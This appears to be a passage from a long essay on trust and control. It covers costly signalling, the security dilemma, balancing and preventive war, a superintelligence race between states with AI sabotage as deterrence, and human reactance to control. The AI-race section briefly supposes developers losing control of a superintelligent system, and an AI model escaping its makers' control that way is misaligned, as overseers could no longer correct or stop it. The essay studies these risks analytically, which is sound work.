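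Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) found a similar gap in experiments on a different kind of signal, meant to show a willingness to fight. Quek randomly gave some participants high resolve and let them spend resources to show it. They were more likely than others to do so, as theory predicts, but the people receiving the signals did not give way as the senders expected. In a study of Israeli legislators, by contrast, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that costly signals did change judgements of resolve, although the size of the effect depended on each legislator's general outlook on foreign policy. A sender that judges a gesture by what it gave up to make it may therefore greatly overrate the gesture's effect on those it most wants to persuade.

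Many decisions also happen in committees, where signals may have even less effect. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when they received new information.

Repeated dealings give each side more chances to learn about the other, but they also let errors spread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model rivals who gradually learn about each other's type while observing each other's actions imperfectly. These rivals can fall into conflict spirals, stay trapped in conflict, or move in and out of it. If one side mistakes an innocent act for an attack and retaliates, the other sees real hostility and may retaliate in turn.

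### Small concessions that invite a return

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a cautious way to start, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries them out on schedule. It invites the other side to respond but doesn't make the steps conditional on a response. It keeps enough arms to defend itself and resists any attempt to take advantage. If the other side reciprocates, it takes larger steps next.

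Small steps limit the damage if the rival turns out to be ambitious. Jervis made a similar point about splitting one large transaction into many small ones, which lets each side see what the other did before risking more. But in the tank example, an invader could also make a small withdrawal without giving up much. GRIT depends on the steps adding up to more than an aggressor would be willing to match, before the aggressor finds an opportunity worth ending its cooperation for.

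The best-known historical test began on 10 June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Western broadcasts. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link that month, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests everywhere but underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence the Kennedy experiment and saw it as support for the idea that unilateral gestures can reduce tension.

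The timing fits, but the two governments might have signed the treaty without the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them eight months before the speech, and they had been negotiating about nuclear tests for years. The thaw also had limits, since both countries went on building missiles.

Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions to the West grew larger over time. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally. US officials dismissed the move as propaganda and did not follow, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. Later that year he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops, including forces in Eastern Europe. Western suspicion declined markedly over these years. Kydd argued that the larger concessions, such as the treaty and the troop cut,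 worked because an expansionist Soviet leader would not have made them.

A supporter of the deterrence model can read the same record differently. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and American pressure may have made the old policy too expensive to continue. A concession that a government can no longer avoid reveals less about its wishes, since an ambitious government might make it too. The Gorbachev years still show that large concessions can coincide with a rapid fall in mistrust, and that a rival can leave a smaller concession unanswered for a year and a half.

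Laboratory studies avoid some of these difficulties. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues found that GRIT-like strategies often raised cooperation in games where both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. But the players risk only small sums of money, while a government that cuts its forces unilaterally may risk its existence.

### Seeing one's own part in another's fear

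Before a government can choose between reassurance and firmness, it has to consider that its rival may be reacting to the government itself. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler call the ability to do this "security dilemma sensibility". It includes understanding that fear may lie behind another's behaviour and, in their words, "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear". *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* treats uncertainty about others as a permanent feature of human relations. Sensibility doesn't remove that uncertainty, but it stops a government from assuming that others share its good opinion of itself.

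The view that a rival's motives are defensive can spread over time. By the mid-1970s, according to figures Jervis cites, 36 percent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. The change might reflect greater insight or a less threatening Soviet Union.

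Direct evidence comes from parallel survey experiments in China and the United States by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. They asked how people in each country interpreted both countries' actions, and prompted some of them to take the other side's perspective. People in both countries showed the pattern the security dilemma predicts, in which each side regards its own actions as defensive and fails to realise how the other perceives them. The pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

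Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed which policies people preferred, often towards escalation. According to Quek and his colleagues, it can backfire when people perceive a threat to their own side's identity or goals. Someone who already believes that a rival wants to dominate may use the exercise to imagine that wish more vividly. Trying to think as an opponent does is therefore no safeguard for a controller that starts with a mistaken view of that opponent.

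Prompts about the dilemma itself have done little better. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025), Bell and Quek surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They asked respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to weaken the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the possibility that each side fears the other. None of these prompts readily reduced people's sense of threat. The failure of the prompt about mutual fear is particularly discouraging because it is close to a direct lesson in security dilemma sensibility. Still, a brief survey prompt is a weak test of what years of study or personal contact could do.

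Results are a little better where the threat is less immediate. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports an experiment with 6,292 American respondents over three waves. Some were asked to consider another country's point of view before they judged an international agreement on climate change or nuclear weapons. This modestly raised support for cooperation with both China and India. The whole effect came from people with weak attachments to a political party.

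These experiments mostly involve ordinary citizens, and leaders might reason better. Kertzer (2022) reviewed 162 paired experimental treatments and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how much elites differ from the public. That makes the survey results harder to dismiss, although leaders, unlike most citizens, can read intelligence reports and telephone the other side.

Abbe recommends perspective seeking instead of relying on imagination alone. Officials should look for information that could prove their assumptions wrong and revise their beliefs when they find it. She also recommends language training and study abroad, since few Americans speak Chinese and travel between the United States and China has declined since 2020. Her advice makes sense given the experiments, in which people had little to go on except what they already believed.

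Even advocates of this kind of self-awareness are not sure it would be enough. *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, an essay from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, criticises both Washington and Beijing for failing to see that each side's actions influence the other's, but it also questions whether either government still has defensive intentions. If both want more than safety, understanding each other's fear will not remove the conflict.

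### Whether anyone can know enough

Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that any of these methods can justify restraint. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, argues that governments should accumulate power because they can never be certain of each other's intentions and have no higher authority to protect them. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concludes that great powers always face the dilemma and that it "almost invariably" makes them compete. He rejects the view that an advantage for defenders would ease the problem.

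Part of this objection holds even if the signal is perfect. As Jervis acknowledged, a government that proves its peaceful intentions today cannot bind its successors. New leaders may have different aims, and weapons take years to replace.

Restraint doesn't require certainty, however. Suppose that treating a frightened rival as an enemy does a government 4 units of harm, through needless arms and lost cooperation, and that trusting an ambitious rival does it 10. Firmness is then better if the chance that the rival is ambitious exceeds 29 percent, and restraint is better if the chance is lower. A government that thought its rival was probably just frightened might still have to arm against it, and if both governments reasoned this way, two peaceful countries would end up hostile to each other. This is the strongest form of the offensive realists' argument, and it doesn't depend on either government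 misperceiving the other.

But the result depends as much on how much harm a mistake would do as on what anyone can know. If the loss from trusting an ambitious rival were only 2, because the government could recover in time, restraint would be better until the chance that the rival was ambitious reached 67 percent. Jervis illustrated the difference with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states before trouble reached it.

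The relationship between Britain and France after Hitler came to power is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the security dilemma never goes away, because each felt safer when the other added arms. An offensive realist could reply that they had a common enemy and that their trust might not have outlasted it. But the case shows that governments can judge intentions well enough to welcome another power's strength when the stakes are very high.

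A government can also make restraint easier for its rival. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both the United States and the Soviet Union would benefit if the Soviets protected their missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival has less to fear from cooperating. The United States would have given up some of its ability to coerce in exchange for a calmer opponent. A state can help by making itself less vulnerable too, since fortifications and distance give it time to wait and see. But if it becomes safe by growing stronger than everyone else, it gives other states a new reason to arm.

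## Alliances and preventive attacks against a rising power

When one state grows stronger, others may balance against it, arming or forming alliances to match its power so that it can't impose its will. Or one of them may start a preventive war to stop the state's rise, attacking now because it expects worse odds later.

Rapid growth helps a state escape balancing but makes a preventive attack more likely. Rival governments need years to raise armies, copy new weapons and negotiate alliances, so a fast-growing state may get ahead before they finish. But if they foresee this, they have a reason to attack first.

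### Balancing against power or against threat

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that one state can rarely dominate the others for long. As its power grows, other states copy its methods and build up their own strength, which he called internal balancing, and form coalitions against it, which he called external balancing. He thought this held in every period of history.

Stephen Walt replied in 1987 that states balance against threats. In his theory, the threat a state poses depends on its power, but also on how near it is, how well its forces can attack and how aggressive it seems. During the Cold War, Western Europe and Japan allied with the United States even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. Walt argued that they did so because the Soviet Union was closer and looked more dangerous.

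Waltz's theory implies that a state that keeps growing will meet opposition however well it behaves, while Walt's implies that it can avoid much of that opposition by seeming harmless or being far away. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that states behaving as Walt describes may help a strong but distant power to dominate them all if they side with it against a weaker neighbour that frightens them more. To prevent any one state from dominating, the others must put aside their lesser quarrels and oppose the strongest.

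### Why a promise may not prevent an attack

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war is costly and a bargain could usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers, which Robert Powell developed in 2006, is the commitment problem: a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose two states divide land that yields 100 units of income today and 100 tomorrow. A war costs each side 20 units, and the winner takes all the income from then on. One state is declining, so its chance of winning a war falls from 70 percent today to 20 percent tomorrow.

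If the declining state attacks today, it can expect 70 percent of 200, minus 20, which is 120. If it waits, the most it can get is 100, all of today's income. The rising state can keep everything tomorrow, because the declining state would then expect only 20 percent of 100, minus 20, from fighting, which is zero. The declining state therefore attacks today, even if the rising state offers it all of today's income.

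Both states would prefer a bargain that gave the declining state all of today's income and 30 units of tomorrow's. The declining state would get 130 instead of the 120 it can expect from a war, and the rising state would get 70 instead of 40. But tomorrow the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 30. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or motives, so better information would not help here, though it might in a security dilemma.

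The danger depends on how large the shift is.

| Declining state's chance of winning tomorrow | Most it can get by waiting | What it can expect from attacking today |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 140 | 120 |
| 50% | 130 | 120 |
| 40% | 120 | 120 |
| 20% | 100 | 120 |

The declining state gains by attacking only if its chance of winning will later fall below 40 percent. A rising state can therefore reduce the danger of attack by growing more slowly, or by giving up something that would protect its rival later, such as a border fortress.

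A large shift in power doesn't always lead to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries became nuclear powers. The expected losses from war may explain some of this restraint. If each side in the example lost 50 instead of 20 by fighting, attacking would bring the declining state only 90, so it would do better to accept its decline and take the 100.

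### How often domination provokes balancing

Most of the evidence for Waltz's theory came from Europe, where, over several centuries, coalitions defeated one attempt after another to dominate the continent. Napoleon's attempt clearly backfired. France controlled much of Europe by 1810, but by the end of 1815 it was back to roughly its 1790 borders, with less territory than when he took power.

William Wohlforth and his colleagues tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. They published the results in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), and in the book edited by Kaufman and colleagues, which contains eight case studies ranging from the Assyrian empire to East Asia before 1900. They left out modern Europe because scholars had developed the theory to explain it.

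In each case, they asked whether one state came to dominate and whether others tried to stop it by arming, copying its methods or forming alliances. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system. Domination was the outcome "over and over again" in these cases.

The editors also checked the result against a larger set of data covering most of the known history of relations between states. The data included more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years, according to *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019). Balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and most systems moved towards domination by a single state over time.

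These results contradict Waltz's claim that domination can hardly last, although the count depends on how the editors defined domination. They classed a system as dominated if one state controlled most of it, even if that state, like Rome, still had powerful neighbours. The results are weaker evidence on whether domination provokes resistance, because a state can conquer its neighbours in spite of a coalition. The political scientist Daniel Nexon drew a similar distinction in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the Duck of Minerva blog. He concluded that strong versions of the theory don't survive the evidence. A weak version might, if it kept the idea that states respond to power but dropped the prediction that their responses produce a balance.

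Whether states ally against a leading power also depends on the kind of power it has. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared how great powers formed coalitions in Europe and in the global maritime system over the past five centuries. Coalitions against the leading power were frequent in Europe but much less so at sea. When naval and global power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

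Their explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. This fits Walt's theory better than Waltz's. But some of the alliances may have had little to do with how states felt about sea power. A country that joined Britain against Napoleon, for example, may have feared the British navy but feared the French army more.

Even on land, balancing may start late. In an earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Levy and Thompson reported that great powers balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading ones. A rising land power might therefore meet little opposition for decades and wrongly conclude that it could safely keep gaining power.

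### When balancing fails

The simplest reason for failure is free-riding. Suppose a rising power threatens five states, and each will lose 10 if nobody stops it. Each can spend 4 on arms, which reduces the loss of all five by 2. If they all spend, each is out only the 4 it spent. But whatever the others do, a state that spends 4 saves itself only 2, so it does better not to spend. If all five spend nothing, each loses 10.

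Geography changes these incentives. A neighbour of the rising power has more to lose and can fight from its own territory. A distant state must pay to move its forces and can hope that the neighbours will resist the rising power without its help. Some states even join the rising power in return for protection or a share of the gains. A skilled expansionist can encourage this by making separate offers to its opponents.

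The wars among the Chinese kingdoms before 221 BC show how balancing against one power can help another. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* examines why the kingdoms balanced successfully against Wei and Qi, two early contenders, but failed against Qin. When Wei attacked Zhao, Qi sent an army against Wei and forced it to withdraw. Later Qi became the threat, and in 284 BC a coalition that included Qin crushed it. Its defeat removed one of the few rivals strong enough to stop Qin, which then conquered all the other kingdoms.

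The essay from Oxford University Press claims that China never again broke up into rival states. This goes too far, since rival states divided China for most of the period between 220 and 589. But the essay offers a useful explanation of why Chinese dominance over the wider region lasted. Chinese rulers rarely tried to conquer Korea, Japan or Vietnam, and exchanges of gifts and tribute kept relations with these neighbours stable. China's dominance depended on common institutions and some acceptance by its neighbours, as well as on overwhelming power.

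Balancing can also fail because the leader is too far ahead. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argue that since the Cold War, no state has formed alliances or armed in ways that meaningfully limit what the United States can do. A critique from the Cato Institute rejects their view that the world has a single dominant power. Some scholars describe other governments' diplomatic efforts to restrain American policy as "soft balancing", but critics consider these ordinary diplomatic friction. If the term covers every disagreement with a strong state, no evidence could count against the claim that soft balancing is happening.

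A powerful state can lose control even if no other state balances against it. According to Defense Priorities, an American think tank, people who favour restraint expect the pursuit of global dominance to defeat itself by provoking other powers and by leading the country to take on more than it can sustain.

### An AI race that invites attack

Some strategists expect the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to gain a lead too large to contest. If so, balancing would be useless after that point, and rivals would have to act beforehand.

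Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this reasoning against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They assume, as those people do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation. But a nuclear-armed rival that expected such an advantage would face the commitment problem with an enormous shift in power, and would regard the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, and hope that a cyberattack or a conventional strike would lead only to a limited war.

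Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a race might avoid this danger. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but that contradicts the second premise. The leader might keep its project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think it would be too large to hide. Or rivals might believe they could win, but then the race is close and the leader can't be sure of victory. Katzke and Futerman add that even if the project succeeded, its makers could lose control of it, or it could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

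They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. A prisoner's dilemma would be worse, because each side would want to race no matter what the other did. The table gives illustrative values for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

With these values, the state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did. The choice therefore depends largely on whether winning alone would be worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it would, because of the dangers of war, lost control and concentrated power. Someone who expects a quick and safe victory will disagree.

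They believe that states could verify an agreement, partly because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give reasons to doubt this. Dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress in AI, and inspectors would have to rule out secret data centres as well as check the known ones. If verification fails, a government might still compete because it fears losing the race more than it fears war.

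### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues start from similar premises but expect the threat of attack to prevent a race for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, none would try.

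Sabotage would avoid the free-riding that weakens alliances, since one capable rival could act alone and would gain enough to justify it. The argument holds only if rivals can also notice a dangerous project in time and damage it without starting a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy and that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They nonetheless recommend that each side warn clearly how it would escalate, be more open about its data centres, and build them far from cities.

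The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A government can wait to retaliate until after a nuclear attack, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded, perhaps without knowing how close it was. It might start a war over a harmless project if it struck too early, or lose its chance if it waited too long. Sabotage could also drive the work into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret, though it may have intended to do so anyway.

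Other researchers doubt that a leader could gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest cite 2025 work by Mitre and colleagues and by Winter-Levy and Lalwani on how demanding the technical conditions would be. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. That might mean finding a rival's submarines and mobile launchers and intercepting any missiles that survived. If the leader were wrong about any of these, it could lose several cities.

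If these doubts are justified, rivals have less reason to attack. But they might still attack if they believed the advantage was possible. Estimates of this risk differ widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues (2025) at the low end.

### Could the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could keep its lead and still convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust. Researchers at RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, two American research organisations, also discussed restraint or related ideas in shorter pieces in 2026.

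They identify two obstacles. The first is the shift in power. A government's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave if nobody could resist it, and a penalty that seems large now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. The second is that intentions change. They change with new leaders, as Jervis noted, and power itself may change what leaders want.

Simply spending money to show good intentions would not help, because an aggressive government would spend it too, like the invader that withdraws its tanks to win its neighbour's trust. Public promises are also weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking one made to an adversary, and foreign governments would have lost much of their power to do so.

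A deposit that the country would lose by breaking its promise could work better in principle. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting its lead. If it has deposited 30 with a third party, it still gains 70 by breaking its promise, so only a deposit above 100 would stop it. No government has tried anything like this on the scale required.

A stronger measure would be to make abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help threaten other countries' survival. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would struggle to check whether they had succeeded. A system that refused to design a weapon might still make discoveries that helped people design one, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest also warn that a technique for making an AI's behaviour permanent could preserve bad principles as well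 as good ones.

They accept that these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Their case for restraint depends on rivals having some doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use the advantage to destroy other states.

Together, these doubts can prevent an attack. In the earlier example, suppose the declining state receives all of today's income and can expect another 50 units tomorrow unless the rising state gains its advantage and exploits it. The declining state then attacks only if it thinks the chance of that is above 60 percent. If it sees an 80 percent chance that the advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that its rival would then get it, and an 80 percent chance that its rival would then exploit it, the combined chance is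 51 percent, and it doesn't attack. If reassurance reduces the last chance to 40 percent, the combined chance falls to 26 percent.

A government that feared for its survival might attack at a much lower probability than one that feared losing income. But Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect to catch up eventually. Reassurance would then have to last only until they did.

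## Why people resist being controlled

Rival governments resist a rising power because they fear what it could do to them. People also resist control that hardly burdens them. For example, an employee who works hard unsupervised may do only the required minimum after a manager sets one. Psychologists usually attribute this resistance to reactance, and economists to control aversion.

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people experience psychological reactance when something threatens or removes a freedom they believe they have. *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) describes reactance as a motivation to restore that freedom. People may do the forbidden thing, want the lost option more than before, or get angry with whoever took it away. Researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. For example,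 the questionnaire in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* asks people whether the video tried to pressure them, whether it irritated them and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable.

Control aversion is a person's tendency to do less for someone who restricts their choices than for someone who does not. It depends on what the restriction reveals about the person who chose it. A broken lift might cause reactance, but it can't cause control aversion because nobody decided to restrict anyone. Reactance should ease if people get more options, while control aversion might ease even if the rule stays the same, as long as people stop taking the rule as a sign of distrust.

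*Neural Mechanisms Underlying Individual Differences in Control-Averse Behavior* (Rudorf, Schmelz and colleagues, 2018) compared the two explanations. In a brain scanner, 51 students divided money between themselves and a series of strangers, choosing from five options that ranged from 99 units for themselves and 1 for the stranger to 80 for each. In half of the 16 rounds, the stranger had ruled out the most selfish option, which the students rarely wanted anyway. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average generosity was 4.34 when they could choose freely and 3.50 when the stranger had restricted them. Of the 51 students, 41 were less generous when restricted.

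Students who took the restriction as distrust, or who saw no good reason for it, reduced their generosity most. These two attitudes explained about half of the differences between individuals. Anger, unhappiness and the wish to use one's remaining freedom were also linked to lower generosity, but adding them did not improve the model. This favours control aversion over reactance, at least in this game. But the students rated their reasons afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

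### How much reactance weakens persuasion

Most research on reactance concerns messages, such as health campaigns that tell people what they must do. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jingyuan Jolie Shi and Zixi Li, combines 33 studies. Forceful wording produced more reactance than milder wording (a correlation of 0.20), so wording accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in reactance. People who felt more anger were less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (−0.18).

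These figures imply a small effect. Forceful wording had a correlation of 0.21 with anger, and anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If forceful wording affected persuasion only by making people angry, its correlation with persuasion would be about 0.21 × −0.23, or −0.05. Negative thoughts may add to this. But some people probably get angry because they already disagree with the advice, so their anger explains less of their refusal than the −0.23 suggests.

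The correlations compare forceful messages only with milder ones. A stern warning might persuade fewer smokers than a gentle one and still persuade more than no warning. The correlations therefore don't support the claim in *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's announcement of these results, that forceful language drives people to do the opposite of what it asks.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), another meta-analysis, covers 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Its results broadly support the theory but vary widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and reduced persuasion was consistent but relatively weak. The number of threatening features in a message, such as "must" or an exclamation mark, did not predict how strongly people reacted.

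Some researchers have warned that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change provoke sceptics. Rode (2022) concludes that such messages may cause reactance in conservatives, but finds no meta-analytic evidence that they backfire. This suggests that people can resent a message and still move slightly towards its position.

Reminding people that they can refuse may also make them more willing to agree. In *The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies with 28,759 participants, ending a request with such a reminder raised compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The technique worked best face to face. People could already refuse without the reminder, so the person asking gives up nothing by adding it. But some of these studies involved requests for small favours, such as a bus fare, and the technique may do less where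 people have strong reasons to refuse.

### When a minimum reduces what people give

In 2006 the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment in which control backfired. One participant, the agent, started with 120 points, and another, the principal, started with none. The agent decided how many points to give up, and the principal received two points for each. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice open or impose a minimum. Pairs were anonymous and played once, so agents had no reputation to protect.

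A selfish agent would give nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum when the principal imposed one. If all agents were selfish, imposing a minimum would always benefit the principal. Falk and Kosfeld tested minimums of 5, 10 and 20 points with different groups. Agents decided what they would give in both cases before learning the principal's choice, so the averages compare the same people with and without the minimum.

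| Minimum available to the principal | Average given if the principal imposed it | Average given if the principal did not | Change in the principal's income from imposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | −25.8 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | −11.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | −2.6 |

The losses at 5 and 10 were statistically significant, but the loss at 20 was not.

The averages combine opposite reactions. Selfish agents gave more because they had to, while many who had been giving well above the minimum gave less. Suppose that without a minimum, half of the agents would give nothing and the other half would give 40, for an average of 20. If any minimum, however low, offends the generous half into giving only 20, then a minimum of 5 lowers the average to 12.5, because the selfish half give just 5. A minimum of 20 brings the average back to 20, because the selfish half must then give 20 as well.

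Moderate control can therefore be the worst policy for this kind of controller. It would do better to impose either nothing or enough that it doesn't need people's goodwill. Imposing that much works only if the controller can enforce everything it wants from people, which is easier with points in a laboratory than with care or initiative at work.

In another version, the experimenters set the minimum of 10 themselves, and agents gave considerably more than when a principal imposed the same minimum. Agents had the same options in both cases, so the principal's decision must have caused the difference. When Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they felt about being controlled, most of those who had cut their gifts described control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy.

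### Smaller effects in later experiments

Economists call these agents' reaction a hidden cost of control. Control backfires only if this cost exceeds what the minimum forces selfish agents to add. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants in all. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found them usually too small to cancel the benefits of control.

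Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which asks how motivated people would be in imagined work situations. The answers resembled those in the original study, even though these participants had behaved differently in the game. The researchers then ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to resist control more readily when resistance is hypothetical, perhaps because the imagined insult stays the same while any gain or loss of money disappears. A controller that asks people how they would react to a new rule may therefore expect more resistance than it will meet.

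In *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) gave 440 students more experience of the game by having them play ten rounds with changing partners. Some students played in a laboratory and others played online, usually at home. Agents chose an effort from 1 to 10, and principals could impose a minimum of 2 or 3.

| Setting | Average effort with no minimum | With a minimum of 2 | With a minimum of 3 |
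|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| Online | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.60 |

Control raised average effort in both settings, though only slightly in the laboratory. About 28 percent of laboratory agents and 17 percent of online agents reduced their effort under control in most rounds, but around half of all agents usually did as little as they could.

The averages again combine opposite reactions. In the laboratory, the highest quarter of choices were 7 or above when principals imposed no minimum, but only 4 or above when they imposed a minimum of 3. Principals still earned most by imposing that minimum. They gained more from extra effort by an idle agent than by a hard-working one, so they benefited when control made agents more alike. For example, two agents who both chose 4 earned their principals 41 points each, while one who chose 1 and another who chose 7 earned them an average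 of 38.

The gap between the two settings fits an argument by the economist Bruno Frey, who expected supervision to do more damage where employer and employee are close. Other experiments partly support him. David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval found that tighter monitoring reduced agents' own motivation only if they had met the principal and worked with the same person repeatedly, though monitoring still increased effort overall. Other researchers found that control did more damage when a shared experience had given people a sense of belonging to the same group, but trying to create that sense through shared tastes in painting made no difference.

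These results could arise because agents punish control or because they reward trust. Gabriel Burdin and colleagues let a third person, who gained nothing from the agent's effort, decide whether to impose the minimum. Effort under control was about the same whether this person or the principal had imposed it. Without control, agents worked harder if the principal, rather than the third person, had left them free. The researchers concluded that agents reward trust and don't punish control. The table is consistent with this, because the gap between laboratory and online effort is large when principals impose nothing and almost disappears under the minimum of 3.

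Falk and Kosfeld's results point the other way, since agents gave less when a principal had imposed the restriction than when it was simply part of the game. The two findings may be compatible, because the third person in Burdin and colleagues' experiment also chose to restrict the agents and could also have seemed distrustful. If people are mainly rewarding trust, a controller that relaxes a rule will gain goodwill only if they believe it could have kept the rule, so relaxing it on the orders of a court or regulator would gain none.

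### What makes control seem legitimate

Employers often defend surveillance by saying that it applies to everyone and protects the company. The American telephone company Verizon did so in its 2001 code of conduct, which reserved the right to search employees' desks, lockers and email. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, tested whether such justifications reduce people's negative reactions to being controlled.

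They suggest that people work as hard as they think others expect them to, because they feel guilty about doing less. If an agent gives x points and believes that the principal expects μ, his satisfaction is

120 − x − θ × max(0, 2(μ − x)),

where θ measures how strongly he feels guilt and is at least one half. Giving one point less than the principal expects saves him a point but costs him at least a point's worth of guilt, so he gives what he thinks she expects. If a minimum of 10 makes him think that she now expects 15 points and not 30, he reduces his gift to 15. If he thinks that she still expects 30, he gives 30 and the minimum has no hidden cost. Schnedler and Vadovic therefore call control legitimate when the agent believes that the principal expects at least as much from him with it as without it.

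They first repeated Falk and Kosfeld's game with a minimum of 10. About 37 percent of agents gave less when they were controlled, and the hidden cost averaged 6.88 points.

They then changed the game in two ways. In one version, each principal had an even chance of facing a computer that always gave as little as possible, and had to decide on the minimum before knowing whether her partner was human. A human agent could therefore see the minimum as protection against the computer. In the other version, the principal started with 20 points and the agent with 110, and the agent could take points as well as give them. Every possible division of the points was the same as before, but the minimum now stopped the agent from taking any of the points the principal already had.

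Hidden costs were significantly lower in both new versions. The result with the computer is easier to interpret, because when the principal has points to lose, agents may also change their minds about how much it is decent to give, even if she imposes nothing. Still, both results suggest that a controller can reduce resistance without weakening a rule, by applying it generally or explaining what it protects.

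### From the laboratory to public mandates

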